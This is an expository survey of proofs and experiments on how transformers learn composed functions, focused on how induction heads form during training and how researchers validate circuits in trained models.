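# How transformers learn compositional functions: proofs about training and the circuits found in trained models

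## What does it take to learn a composed function?

A composed function feeds the output of one operation into another. If $f$ takes a person to a sport and $g$ takes a sport to a day, then $g(f(x))$ takes a person to a day. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, learn some composed functions from examples, and researchers study how in two ways. Theorists prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, brings the weights of a simplified transformer to a solution. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a transformer after ordinary training to work out which parts compute the function. The second group has mostly described what networks learn, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes, and has said much less about how and why the learned mechanisms form.

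*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two prompts. The first states that John plays football and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks which day John plays. Answering takes two lookups, or hops, from John to football and from football to Sunday. Both links are in the prompt. The second prompt is the same except that John plays quarterback. Nothing in it connects a quarterback with football, so that link has to come from the model's weights.

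The model has to learn different things in the two versions. An in-context link changes from prompt to prompt, so the model needs a general procedure for looking links up, whereas a memorised link is the same in every prompt and the model has to store each one during training.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding, usually with information about its position. From then on every position carries one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplified update for position $t$ at layer $\ell$:

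$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t))$$

In most models, the MLP acts after the attention output has been added to the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel, in which whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it. Composition depends on this because a second operation can then work on the result of a first.

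Attention moves information between positions. Write the residual vectors as the columns of a matrix $X$. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, an attention head computes

$$\mathrm{attn}(X) = X + W_{OV}\, X\, \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top W_{KQ} X)$$

with the softmax taken over each column. For a single position $t$ this means

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_s a_{s,t}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad a_{s,t} = \frac{\exp(x_s^\top W_{KQ}\, x_t)}{\sum_r \exp(x_r^\top W_{KQ}\, x_t)}$$

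The key-query matrix $W_{KQ}$ scores every position $s$ as a source for position $t$, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from those sources. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two roles are separable, so a researcher can study where a head attends separately from what it copies. Language models run several heads per layer and mask out positions after $t$.

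The MLP, a small feedforward network, works on each position separately. Without constant terms, it has the form $\sum_u g(k_u \cdot x)\, v_u$, where $x$ is the input and $g$ is a nonlinear function. Each neuron $u$ compares the input with a pattern $k_u$ and adds the vector $v_u$ in proportion to its activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a key-value memory, which makes the MLP a natural place to look for memorised facts. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLPs than attention and left MLPs out of most of their analysis. The proof by Wang and colleagues also leaves them out.

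A readout matrix turns the last residual vector into one score per vocabulary word, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct word. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss.

### One lookup, with numbers

In a small example, the prompt contains four facts, each already stored at a single position: John–football, Mary–chess, football–Sunday and chess–Monday. Each of the six words has its own one-hot vector (a 1 in that word's coordinate, 0 elsewhere). The residual stream has three blocks, for the subject, the object and a result that starts out empty. The model gives its answer at John's position. That position already holds football, so the model still has to find the fact about football and retrieve its day.

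Let $W_{KQ}$ compare the object at the asking position with the subject at every position, and give a score of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise. The four scores from John's position are 0, 0, 5 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 148.4 and 1, so the football–Sunday position gets an attention weight of 0.980 and each of the others gets about 0.007. Let $W_{OV}$ copy the object block into the result block, which then contains 0.980 of Sunday and small amounts of the other three objects. If the readout multiplies the result by 10, Sunday gets a probability of 0.9997 and the loss is about 0.0003.

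That solution was written by hand. Suppose training starts instead from $W_{KQ} = 0$, with everything else unchanged. Attention is then uniform, Sunday gets a probability of 0.24, and the loss is 1.43. The derivative of the loss is −1.875 with respect to the score of the football–Sunday position and +0.625 with respect to each of the others, so a step of gradient descent raises the right score and lowers the wrong ones. But one prompt isn't enough to determine why that position was right. The same step also raises the score of any fact whose object is Sunday, which would shift attention toward the wrong fact in a prompt where the chess match falls on Sunday. If the days vary at random across many prompts, these accidental contributions average out, leaving the comparison between matching words. The proof by Wang and colleagues relies on a cancellation of this kind.

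If we put quarterback at John's position, the lookup fails, because no fact has quarterback as its subject and so every score is 0. One repair is to add the term $5\, e_{\text{football}}\, e_{\text{quarterback}}^\top$ to the part of $W_{KQ}$ that compares objects with subjects. The fact about football then scores 5 whenever the asking position holds quarterback. A matrix built as a sum of such outer products is an associative memory, and Wang and colleagues store memorised links this way in the first layer of their construction. Another repair puts the link in an MLP one layer earlier, where a neuron that responds to quarterback adds football to the residual stream. The original matching then finds the fact about football. Both repaired models answer Sunday, so we can't tell from that answer which repair was used.

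The example also leaves out a step that ordinary text requires. There, "John" and "football" appear at different positions, so an earlier head has to combine information about them at one position. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, also need an earlier head to do this.

### Existing, learnable, learned

A function is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it. Researchers usually show this by writing down the weights and checking that they compute the function, as above. For a task that alternates $k$ links from the prompt with $k$ memorised ones, Wang and colleagues construct a transformer with only $\log_2 k + 1$ layers.

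Showing that some setting of a transformer's weights computes a function does not show that training would find those weights. The standard example is PARITY, the function that determines whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) note that transformers with layer normalisation (a rescaling step inside each layer) can represent PARITY but fail to learn it in practice. The difficulty appears to be PARITY's sensitivity, since flipping any single bit changes the answer. They prove that, for long enough inputs, if a function has too few strings whose answer stays the same whichever single bit is flipped, the weights that compute such functions occupy zero volume in the space of weights, so a random starting point almost surely misses them. The theorem concerns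 randomly drawn weights, but they observed in experiments that the bias against such functions persists after training. They call their work an initial step towards connecting sensitivity with what optimisation can find.

A function is learnable, by contrast, if training finds a suitable setting with feasible data and compute. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), most transformer theory barely addresses this question. A convergence proof would settle it. Such a proof fixes an architecture, a data distribution, a starting point and a training procedure, then follows the gradient and bounds the final error. The result is only as general as these choices. Wang and colleagues set the output-value matrices by hand to match their construction and start the key-query matrices at zero. They train on a curriculum (data ordered from easy to hard), and in each stage they take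 one large gradient step on the key-query matrices and one on the readout. These assumptions make the mathematics tractable, but language models are not trained this way, so experiments are needed to test whether the conclusion holds without them.

Training may settle on another solution even when it can reach a good one. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph have a path between them, a task that amounts to composing single steps. The models were almost perfect on new random 20-node graphs of the kind used in training, but when the graphs were made of two separate ten-node chains, they got almost none entirely right.

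Lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can handle paths of up to $3^L$ steps. Two layers can therefore handle nine steps, the length of the longest path in a ten-node chain. Based on an analysis of the gradients, they attribute the failure to training graphs with paths too long for the model. Training on those graphs favours a heuristic that predicts a connection whenever both nodes have many neighbours. When they kept only graphs within the model's capacity, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the real algorithm.

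Pretrained language models also use shortcuts. In the John example, the shortcut would be a stored association that links John directly to Sunday, skipping football. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such shortcuts.

### How researchers test a circuit

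To find out which solution a model learned, researchers have to examine its internal components. They look for a circuit, which is a set of connected components that has been shown to carry out a particular computation. Showing this is the hard part, because a picture of an attention head attending to the right word doesn't establish that the model's answer depends on that head. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a circuit as closer to a causal model than to a visualisation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes reverse engineering as a cycle of decomposition, description and then validation.

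Researchers validate a circuit mostly by intervening on the model. In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over other prompts, and measures how much worse the answer gets. Patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on a prompt where John plays football and on the same prompt with chess, then copies one component's activation from the chess run into the football run. If the answer changes from Sunday to Monday, that activation carries the information about which sport John plays. Path patching swaps activations only along chosen connections between components.

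These ablations test whether a model needs a component, but they can mislead. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing activations or adding noise can push a model into states it never reaches on real text, and that later components sometimes compensate for the damage, which makes an important head look unnecessary. A complementary test runs the proposed circuit alone to check whether it is sufficient. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic with variables and ran its addition circuit alone. The circuit got 99.94% of all number pairs right.

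### Four kinds of check

Experiments can test the predictions of a proof about training at different depths. The papers have no common terms for these depths, so the labels below are only a way of sorting the evidence.

| Check | What the experimenter does | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Own-model | Runs the simplified model and training procedure that the proof assumes | Whether ordinary training behaves the same way |
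| Behavioural | Compares the prediction with the loss or accuracy of an ordinarily trained transformer | Which computation produces the accuracy |
| Circuit | Compares the predicted solution with the weights or attention patterns of an ordinarily trained transformer | How and in what order the parts formed |
| Timing | Tests whether the parts form in the predicted order or at the predicted time | Whether they form for the reason given in the proof |

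Wang and colleagues ran their curriculum on a five-layer model that matched the theorem exactly, and the loss for each difficulty level fell to zero after its stage. A second run, on a four-layer model, did the same for their other theorem, which covers training on all the difficulty levels at once. They then trained a standard transformer, with MLPs, layer normalisation and the Adam optimiser, on compositions of length four. As predicted, it learned the task when the data also contained lengths one and two, and failed without them. The accuracy curves don't show whether its layers divide the work as they do in the construction.

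The theorem in *Assign and Add* predicts an associative memory in the second layer's key-query matrix. As a circuit check, Exoo and colleagues looked at the trained weights and found a matching pattern. They also tracked the parts of the circuit through training and saw addition form before the lookup of variables. This order supports the theorem's assumption that addition is already in place, but it is a weaker timing check than a confirmed prediction would be.

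Researchers can make behavioural, circuit and timing checks on a small transformer trained for one task or on a pretrained language model, but a timing check needs checkpoints saved during training. An own-model check applies by definition only to the simplified model. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying training dynamics, notes that most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at one checkpoint. A circuit found that way may be missing from a larger model, or from the same model trained with another random seed.

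A model that passes one check can fail another. The graph models of Ye and colleagues would have passed a behavioural check on random graphs even though they relied on node degrees. A circuit can match a proof's final weights even if its parts formed in a different order. And a model that stores the quarterback link in its MLP would fail a circuit check against a proof that puts the link in the key-query matrix, even if it answered every question correctly.

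## How do proofs explain the formation of an induction head?

Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They appear in language models, but the proofs about them concern small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Five papers from 2023 to 2025 prove, under various simplifications, that gradient descent produces an induction head or a generalised one. They describe largely the same finished mechanism but give different accounts of how training produces it.

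### The mechanism on five tokens

The sequence C A B D A should continue with B. In the first layer, a previous-token head has every position attend to the one before it and copy that token into its own residual stream. An output-value matrix turns the copy into a different vector from the token's ordinary embedding, so the next layer can distinguish a position that holds A from one that follows A. Position 3 now holds B plus a marker for the preceding A.

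In the second layer, the induction head compares the token at position 5, A, with the markers at earlier positions. Only position 3 has the marker for A, so the head attends there and copies B, which the readout turns into the prediction.

The second head can't do this alone. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the positions of B and of the final A share no information until the first layer has acted. The second lookup runs over the results of the first, so the two heads compute a composed function. This is the smallest case of composition, because it uses the minimum of two heads in successive layers and each head does one simple thing.

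Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, measured how much the second layer matters. They generated sequences from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that in each sequence, each of a few trigger characters always had the same successor, drawn afresh for that sequence. From a trigger's second appearance onwards, a model can predict its successor, but only from the context. A two-layer transformer with MLPs got over 99% of these successors right when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model got around 55%.

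To explain the weights, Bietti and colleagues describe the head as three associative memories. Let $e_k$ be the embedding of token $k$, $p_t$ the embedding of position $t$, and $u_k$ the readout vector that scores token $k$. Let $R$ be the first layer's output-value matrix and $V$ the second layer's value matrix. Both keep their random starting values and serve only to relabel tokens. In the notation used earlier, with the attended position on the left and the asking position on the right, the head consists of

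$$W_{KQ}^{(1)} = \sum_{t} p_{t-1}\, p_t^\top, \qquad W_{KQ}^{(2)} = \sum_k (R e_k)\, e_k^\top, \qquad W_O^{(2)} = \sum_k u_k\, (V e_k)^\top$$

The first matrix pairs each position with the one before it. The second pairs each token with its own "came just before" marker. The third pairs the copied form of a token with that token's readout vector. Multiplying the first two, which are the key-query matrices, by a large constant sharpens the attention.

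The memories work only if the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In 128 dimensions, which Bietti and colleagues mostly used, a random embedding's inner product with itself is about 1, and its inner product with another embedding is typically around 0.09.

### Why one gradient step stores pairs

Nothing so far explains why training should produce sums of outer products. The reason lies in the form of the gradient. Suppose a model predicts a class $y$ from a vector $x$ through a single matrix $W$, with score $u_k^\top W x$ for class $k$. Under the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to that score is $\hat p_k(x) - \mathbb{1}[y=k]$, the predicted probability minus 1 for the right class or 0 for a wrong one. The derivative of the score with respect to $W$ is $u_k x^\top$. The chain rule gives

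$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_k(x) - \mathbb{1}[y=k])\; u_k x^\top\big]$$

So the gradient is a sum of outer products whatever the data look like. Now start from $W=0$ with $N$ equally common classes, so that every predicted probability is $1/N$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k u_k\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average input among examples of class $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all examples. The step pairs each class with whatever sets its inputs apart, and anything the classes have in common cancels.

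This cancellation matters because a residual stream holds many pieces of information at once. Bietti and colleagues give the example of inputs $x = e_y + p_t$, where the token determines the class and the position $t$ is random noise. The average position is the same for every class, so it cancels in $\mu_k - \bar\mu$. With four classes and exactly orthogonal embeddings, after one step the right class scores $3\eta/16$ and each wrong class scores $-\eta/16$, whatever the token's position. Further steps change the coefficients of the outer products but keep the same form.

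The memories are linear, so the response to the sum of two embeddings is always the sum of the separate responses. This means that one such matrix can't store an output specific to a pair of tokens. Bietti and colleagues note that doing so would require a nonlinear component, such as an MLP. An induction head doesn't need one, because each of its three memories responds to one embedding and not to the others.

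### Three steps from the output backwards

Bietti and colleagues apply the argument three times, once per matrix, starting at the output. Each sequence has one trigger token, which appears for the second time at the last position. The label is the token that followed the trigger's first appearance, and all other tokens are random. Our five-token sequence is an example, with A as the trigger and B as the label.

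The first step trains $W_O^{(2)}$. Attention is still uniform, so the second layer passes on an average of everything in the sequence. Across all the sequences whose answer is B, only B is reliably present in that average. Subtracting the overall average leaves B's embedding, and the step stores the pair $u_B (V e_B)^\top$, as it does for every other token. The predictions stay close to chance because B has no more weight in the average than C or D.

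The second step trains $W_{KQ}^{(2)}$. Since $W_O^{(2)}$ now maps each copied token to its own score, more attention to position 3, which holds the answer, lowers the loss. The gradient therefore strengthens the match between the query token, A, and whatever is distinctive about position 3. The first layer is untrained, so each position has received a plain average of the tokens up to and including itself. The share of A in these averages is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 at the five positions, with a mean of 0.297. The share at position 3 is 0.037 above the mean. This surplus, averaged over many sequences, is the signal that pairs A with its marker. For sequences of length $T$, it is of order $1/T$.

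The example also shows why two steps aren't enough. Positions 2 and 5 contain more of A than position 3 does. According to Bietti and colleagues, the second-layer head at this stage attends to everything from the first trigger onwards, and the model is likely to predict the trigger itself.

The third step trains $W_{KQ}^{(1)}$. With the later parts in place, the loss falls if position 3 carries a purer marker for A, which requires it to attend more to position 2. The step therefore adds $p_2\,p_3^\top$ to this matrix. In other sequences the trigger is at other positions, and the contributions from all sequences add up to the previous-token matrix.

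The theorem relies on many simplifications. The gradients are averages over infinite data, and the dimension is "large enough" without a stated bound. The embeddings and the matrices $R$ and $V$ stay frozen, each layer has a single trainable key-query matrix, and there is no MLP. In the second step, Bietti and colleagues restrict the attention keys to the first layer's output, and the queries and copied values to the original embeddings. In the third, they replace the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation and have the first layer attend by position alone. The theorem also fixes the order of the steps in advance, so it shows that training from the output backwards works, but not that a model trained all at once would follow that order.

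The guarantee also requires the vocabulary size $N$ to be large compared with $T^2$, where $T$ is the sequence length. This is because the useful signal in the second step is of order $1/T$, while the error bound is of order $T/N$. Bietti and colleagues call part of this bound crude and say it could be tightened. Their experiments used 65 characters and sequences of length 256, for which $T^2$ is about 65,000, so where the results agree with the theorem, they support its conclusion more than its proof.

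### What happens when the layers train together

For those experiments, Bietti and colleagues measured each matrix's progress as the fraction of its intended pairs that it retrieves correctly. They first applied this measure to their simplified architecture, trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and momentum instead of in three separate steps. They froze some matrices for the first 300 iterations to see which depended on which. The output matrix learned its pairs even when it trained alone, but the key-query matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had. The second layer's key-query matrix was easier to learn before the first layer's than after it, though training the two together seemed to help. These results support the prescribed order in their own simplified model, under a looser training procedure.

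They also found that the first layer learned to attend one step back much sooner at early positions than at late ones. Their explanation is that it's enough to mark the first appearance of each trigger, which usually comes early in a sequence. When the model also had to predict the ordinary letters, it learned the general letter-pair statistics first and the induction head later.

A further run was closer to normal practice, using a model with a nonlinear MLP, layer normalisation and all parameters trainable, including the embeddings. The progress measures followed much the same course as before. Since they are computed from the weights at successive moments, the run counts as both a circuit check and a timing check, on a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and synthetic data. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the previous-token work, but the induction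 behaviour was spread over several second-layer heads, and it was no longer clear which matrix to compare with the theory.

### How the first layer finds the right position

The previous token is the right one to copy in this task only because of how the data are generated. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) ask how the first layer could discover any fixed pattern of dependence. In their task, each position has at most one parent, which is an earlier position, and the parent's token determines the probabilities for the child's token. The graph of parent relations is the same in every sequence, but the table of transition probabilities is new each time. To predict what follows a randomly chosen last token, the model has to store the graph in its weights and estimate the transition probabilities from the prompt.

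If every position's parent is the one just before it, the sequence is a Markov chain and the solution is an induction head. This head differs slightly from the copying head above because it averages over the tokens that followed all earlier occurrences of the current token. If A was followed once by B and once by C, the head gives B and C probability one half each.

The proof depends on what the first layer's gradient measures. Nichani and colleagues show that its entry for two positions contains their $\chi^2$ mutual information, which for two variables $X$ and $Y$ is

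$$I_{\chi^2}(X;Y) = \sum_{a,b}\frac{\big(P(a,b)-P(a)P(b)\big)^2}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This measure is zero when the variables are independent and grows with their dependence. By the data processing inequality, information can't increase as it passes along a chain, so a token shares at least as much information with its parent as with any token further back. In a two-state chain that keeps its state with probability 0.9 at each step, the measure is 0.64 between neighbours and 0.41 at distance two. The largest gradient entries therefore mark the edges of the graph, and the first layer's attention scores converge to that graph.

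Nichani and colleagues prove a stronger kind of result than the three-step argument, showing that training recovers the graph and brings the loss on the data distribution towards zero. They also work in the opposite regime, with sequences much longer than the vocabulary, because estimating frequencies takes repeated observations. Their proof requires the one-parent assumption and a simplified transformer with a "disentangled" residual stream, where each layer appends its output to the stream instead of adding it. A disentangled transformer can compute the same functions as an ordinary attention-only one, but gradient descent may train the two differently.

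Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers by gradient descent for about 131,000 steps on several different graphs. In the first layer, only the entries linking positions grew, and they converged to the graph. In the second layer and the readout, the only large blocks were close to the identity matrix, so they matched and copied tokens unchanged. For graphs with several parents per position, which the theorem doesn't cover, they wrote down a solution that divides the graph among several heads and report that trained models learned it. These tests compare weights, as a circuit check does, but the architecture was chosen to suit the theory, so they are closer to own-model checks.

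*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to several parents. Each token depends on $n$ earlier tokens, its parents, at fixed distances that the model has to learn. A single previous-token head can't copy all of them, so the first attention layer copies tokens from a window of recent positions. The MLP has a role for the first time. Together with a normalisation step, it selects the copied tokens that carry information about the next one, using a modified version of the same $\chi^2$ measure. The second attention layer then compares the selected tokens at each earlier position with those at the end of the prompt, and predicts the next token from what followed the closest matches. With one parent, this reduces to the ordinary induction head.

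Chen and colleagues prove that training converges in three phases. First the MLP settles on a set of parents, then each first-layer head concentrates on one of them, and finally the second layer's attention sharpens. Their architecture is richer than those in the earlier proofs but still specialised. First-layer attention depends only on relative position. The MLP has one trainable coefficient for each small subset of heads in place of ordinary neurons, so the first phase can be tested only in their own model. Chen and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed the three phases and the final mechanism.

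### Why the head forms late

Bietti and colleagues observed that the induction head formed after the model had learned the simpler letter statistics. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, prove that a similar delay occurs in a model with six trainable parameters. The target has two parts. The first is a simple 4-gram rule that outputs the token two places before the last one, and the second is the output of an induction head. Each token is a single random number, and $\alpha^*$ sets the weight of the first part relative to the second.

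They train the first layer alone until it has become a previous-token head and then freeze it, so the theorem about delay concerns only the second layer. There, training passes through four phases. The model learns the 4-gram part almost at once, while at least 99% of the induction part's loss remains. The induction part then sits on a plateau, drops suddenly, and converges. For sequences of length $L$, the plateau lasts for a time of order

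$$\frac{(1+\alpha^*)^2\, L\, \log(1/\sigma)}{w^{*2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the initial weights and $w^*$ sets how sharply the target induction head matches tokens.

Two effects produce the delay. The logarithm arises because the second layer finds matching tokens through a key-query product of two weights, both of which start at $\sigma$. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so small weights grow exponentially and take a time proportional to $\log(1/\sigma)$ to become noticeable. Reducing $\sigma$ from $0.01$ to $0.0001$ therefore doubles the plateau. The 4-gram part instead depends on a single positional weight, which grows at a steady rate from the beginning. The remaining factor, $(1+\alpha^*)^2 L$, reflects how little the induction part contributes to the loss at the start, which weakens its gradient.

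Wang, E and colleagues ran their six-number model with $L=40$ and saw the four phases. The phases appeared again when they replaced the random numbers with plus and minus ones. Both experiments checked the theory only on the paper's own model. In a 100-dimensional version, plain gradient descent was still on the plateau when the run ended, while the Adam optimiser left it after several smaller plateaus.

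They then trained both layers of a standard two-layer transformer together on Wikipedia text, and its loss also plateaued. The positional weights grew first, and the loss left the plateau as the key-query weights began growing rapidly. These results provide a behavioural check and part of a timing check, but they tracked only the overall size of all positional weights and all key-query weights, pooled across layers and heads. Growth in those totals fits the proposed cause of the delay but doesn't establish that an induction head formed.

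### Three numbers that learn together

The proofs so far either fix the order of training or separate the layers. Wang, E and colleagues mention that Nichani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also train layer by layer. Muşat and colleagues instead let all parts of the model learn at once, using a model small enough to analyze. Each prompt contains $N$ item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the model has to give that item's label.

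The analysis begins with a disentangled two-layer transformer with $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the embedding dimension. If the weights start at zero, each step uses the whole data distribution, and rotations leave that distribution unchanged, then training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace. The proof is a symmetry argument. Rotating all the items, for example, leaves the distribution unchanged, so it must leave the average gradient unchanged too. The only matrices that every rotation leaves unchanged are multiples of the identity, so each block of weights reduces to one or two numbers. For $D=16$, 19 numbers determine all 7,168 weights.

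In simulations, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they make up an induction head. $\alpha$ sets how strongly each label attends to its own item in the first layer, $\beta$ sets how strongly the final item attends to labels that have retrieved a matching item, and $\gamma$ scales the output. When Muşat and colleagues removed the other 16 numbers, the head formed in much the same way, but slightly faster.

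With orthonormal inputs and the queried pair always last, the loss has a closed form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma^2\,\frac{s^2+2N-1}{(s+2N-1)^2} - \frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1} + 1, \qquad s = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\right)$$

The fraction $s/(s+2N-1)$ is the final item's attention to the right label. At the start, $s=1$, so attention is uniform and gradient descent can improve only $\gamma$, which grows at rate $(1-\gamma)/N$. The model learns to output the average of the context, which includes the right label. Once $\gamma$ is near 1, $\beta$ grows at a rate of about $1/(2N^2)$. One factor of $1/N$ comes from the diluted attention in the second layer, and the other comes from the equally diluted marker from the untrained first layer. The rate for $\alpha$ is about $\beta$ times the rate for $\beta$, so for long contexts $\alpha \approx \beta^2/2$, and $\alpha$ is still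 near 1/8 when $\beta$ reaches 1/2.

Muşat and colleagues prove that the three numbers always pass 1/2 in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. $\gamma$ takes time proportional to $N$, and the other two take time proportional to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the head take about four times as long to form. Bietti and colleagues prescribed the same order, with the output first and the first layer last, but Muşat and colleagues derive it from the equations. In Chen and colleagues' proof, the second layer's attention sharpens last instead, so the sequence in which an induction head forms may depend on the task and on which parts train when. A later, more general theory builds on the same kind of reduction.

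By the paper's definition, an induction head can exist while the model is still more or less averaging its context. With $N=16$, the head counts as formed when $\alpha$ reaches 1/2 and $\beta$ is about 1, but the formula then gives the right label 3.3% of the attention, compared with 3.1% under uniform attention. The $N^2$ law therefore gives the time when the head starts to grow. Growth then speeds up because $e^\alpha$ appears in the growth rates.

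To test the law, Muşat and colleagues measured the times in the three-number model for a range of values of $N$, with the orthonormal inputs, zero starting weights and last-pair queries that the theorem assumes. They lowered the threshold for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1 to make the gap between them clearer. The order was as predicted, and the total time approached a quadratic curve. They ran this test on their own simplified model. They also ran a separate test on their disentangled model with all its weights free, and the weights ended up with the predicted 19-number structure.

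Muşat and colleagues also trained an ordinary attention-only transformer for 300 steps, using AdamW and eight pairs per prompt. Its weights contained the three expected patterns: attention one step back in the first layer, matching on the retrieved token in the second, and direct copying at the output. This check of the circuit isn't independent, because they designed the simplified model after seeing these weights. They didn't measure the order or the $N^2$ law in the ordinary transformer.

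## Do induction heads form that way in trained models?

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed language models through training and saw induction heads appear abruptly early in training. At about the same time, the models became much better at in-context learning, measured by how much better they predicted words late in a passage than words near its start. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) report in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* that the models in such observations range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

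Induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, but the timing alone doesn't show that the heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues could test this in small models by intervening. Removing the induction heads reduced in-context learning. One-layer models normally lack the sudden improvement, but they showed it when the architecture was changed to let a single layer combine each token with the one before it. For larger models with MLPs, the evidence was correlational. The heads appeared when in-context learning improved, and some of them also matched looser patterns, such as a passage and its translation.

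Some later work questions the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning in general. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) mentions work that credits a different set of heads with learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. How induction heads form is a separate question from what they do, and it is easiest to study in small transformers.

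### Both heads in ordinary two-layer transformers

Gonon and colleagues designed a task that makes the circuit form reliably. The prompt is a sequence of random Gaussian vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$ followed by a query $e$, and the model has to output a vector $v$:

$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W\,e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

The query resembles one vector, at a hidden position $t_0$, and the answer is a fixed linear function of the vector after it. $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. Because the vectors are new in every prompt, the model can't memorise which one follows which. The matching vector also has the same distribution as the others, so the model can find it only by comparing the vectors with the query.

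In the main run, Gonon and colleagues used AdamW to train a standard two-layer transformer with the Llama 3 architecture, including MLPs and nine heads per layer. The prompt had eight 16-dimensional vectors, and the query's correlation with its match was 0.69. They scored every head on how much it attended to the preceding vector and on how much the query attended to the vector after the match. At step 120, no head stood out on either score. By step 200, the loss had dropped, first-layer heads had become previous-token heads and second-layer heads had become induction heads, with the best scores close to 1. The learning rate was still rising during those 200 steps, which may have made the change look sharper.

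Models with two to 32 layers all developed the circuit, and a one-layer model never solved the task. The change came later and was less abrupt when Gonon and colleagues weakened the correlation or lengthened the prompt relative to the vectors' dimension. They also froze all of a trained model except its input and output embeddings, which they retrained on images of handwritten characters. This model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed by a model trained from scratch, so what the heads had learned was not specific to Gaussian vectors.

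Their theorem covers only part of this, because it fixes the previous-token head and the output in advance and trains only the second layer's key-query matrix by gradient descent. If the loss goes to zero and some technical conditions hold, the matrix keeps growing at a logarithmic rate while its direction approaches the one that best separates true matches from false ones. Attention therefore concentrates increasingly on the right position. In simulations of this reduced model, some runs reached the predicted direction, while others had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.95 with it when training stopped. Since the first head is there from the start, the theorem can't explain why the two heads appear together.

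Attention scores also don't show whether the model uses the heads. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, tested this in a two-layer attention-only model. Each prompt listed pairs of neighbouring items from a ranking, with labels showing which item in each pair ranked higher, and then repeated one pair. The loss fell suddenly after about 12,000 steps. At the same moment, the second-layer heads began attending much more to the right label than to the wrong ones. The paper calls this difference induction strength.

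They then removed the second-layer heads one at a time. Only one removal did much damage, and that head had low induction strength. But when they kept that head and just one other, the model did better when the other head had higher induction strength. The induction heads were redundant, which removing one head at a time couldn't reveal. The model also needed a head that a researcher would have dismissed based on its attention pattern. The induction circuit didn't form when the same kind of model was pretrained on linear regression problems, and its attention was diffuse.

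### Averages before pairs

The equations of Muşat and colleagues predict a stage before the induction head forms in which the model returns an average of its context. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) reports such a stage in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains with two to eight symbols. Each sequence had new transition probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the prompt.

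Suppose there are three symbols and the prompt is A B A C A B A. A model that ignores the context gives each symbol a probability of 1/3. A model that counts symbols predicts A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. An induction head that averages over the symbols that have followed A predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with 1/3. According to Aoyama and colleagues' account of the experiment, the transformers' predictions went through these three stages in order.

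This checks both what the model does and when, but only from its outputs. The middle stage would be expected if the output matrix learns to copy while attention is still uniform. It doesn't show which of the two attention layers learns next.

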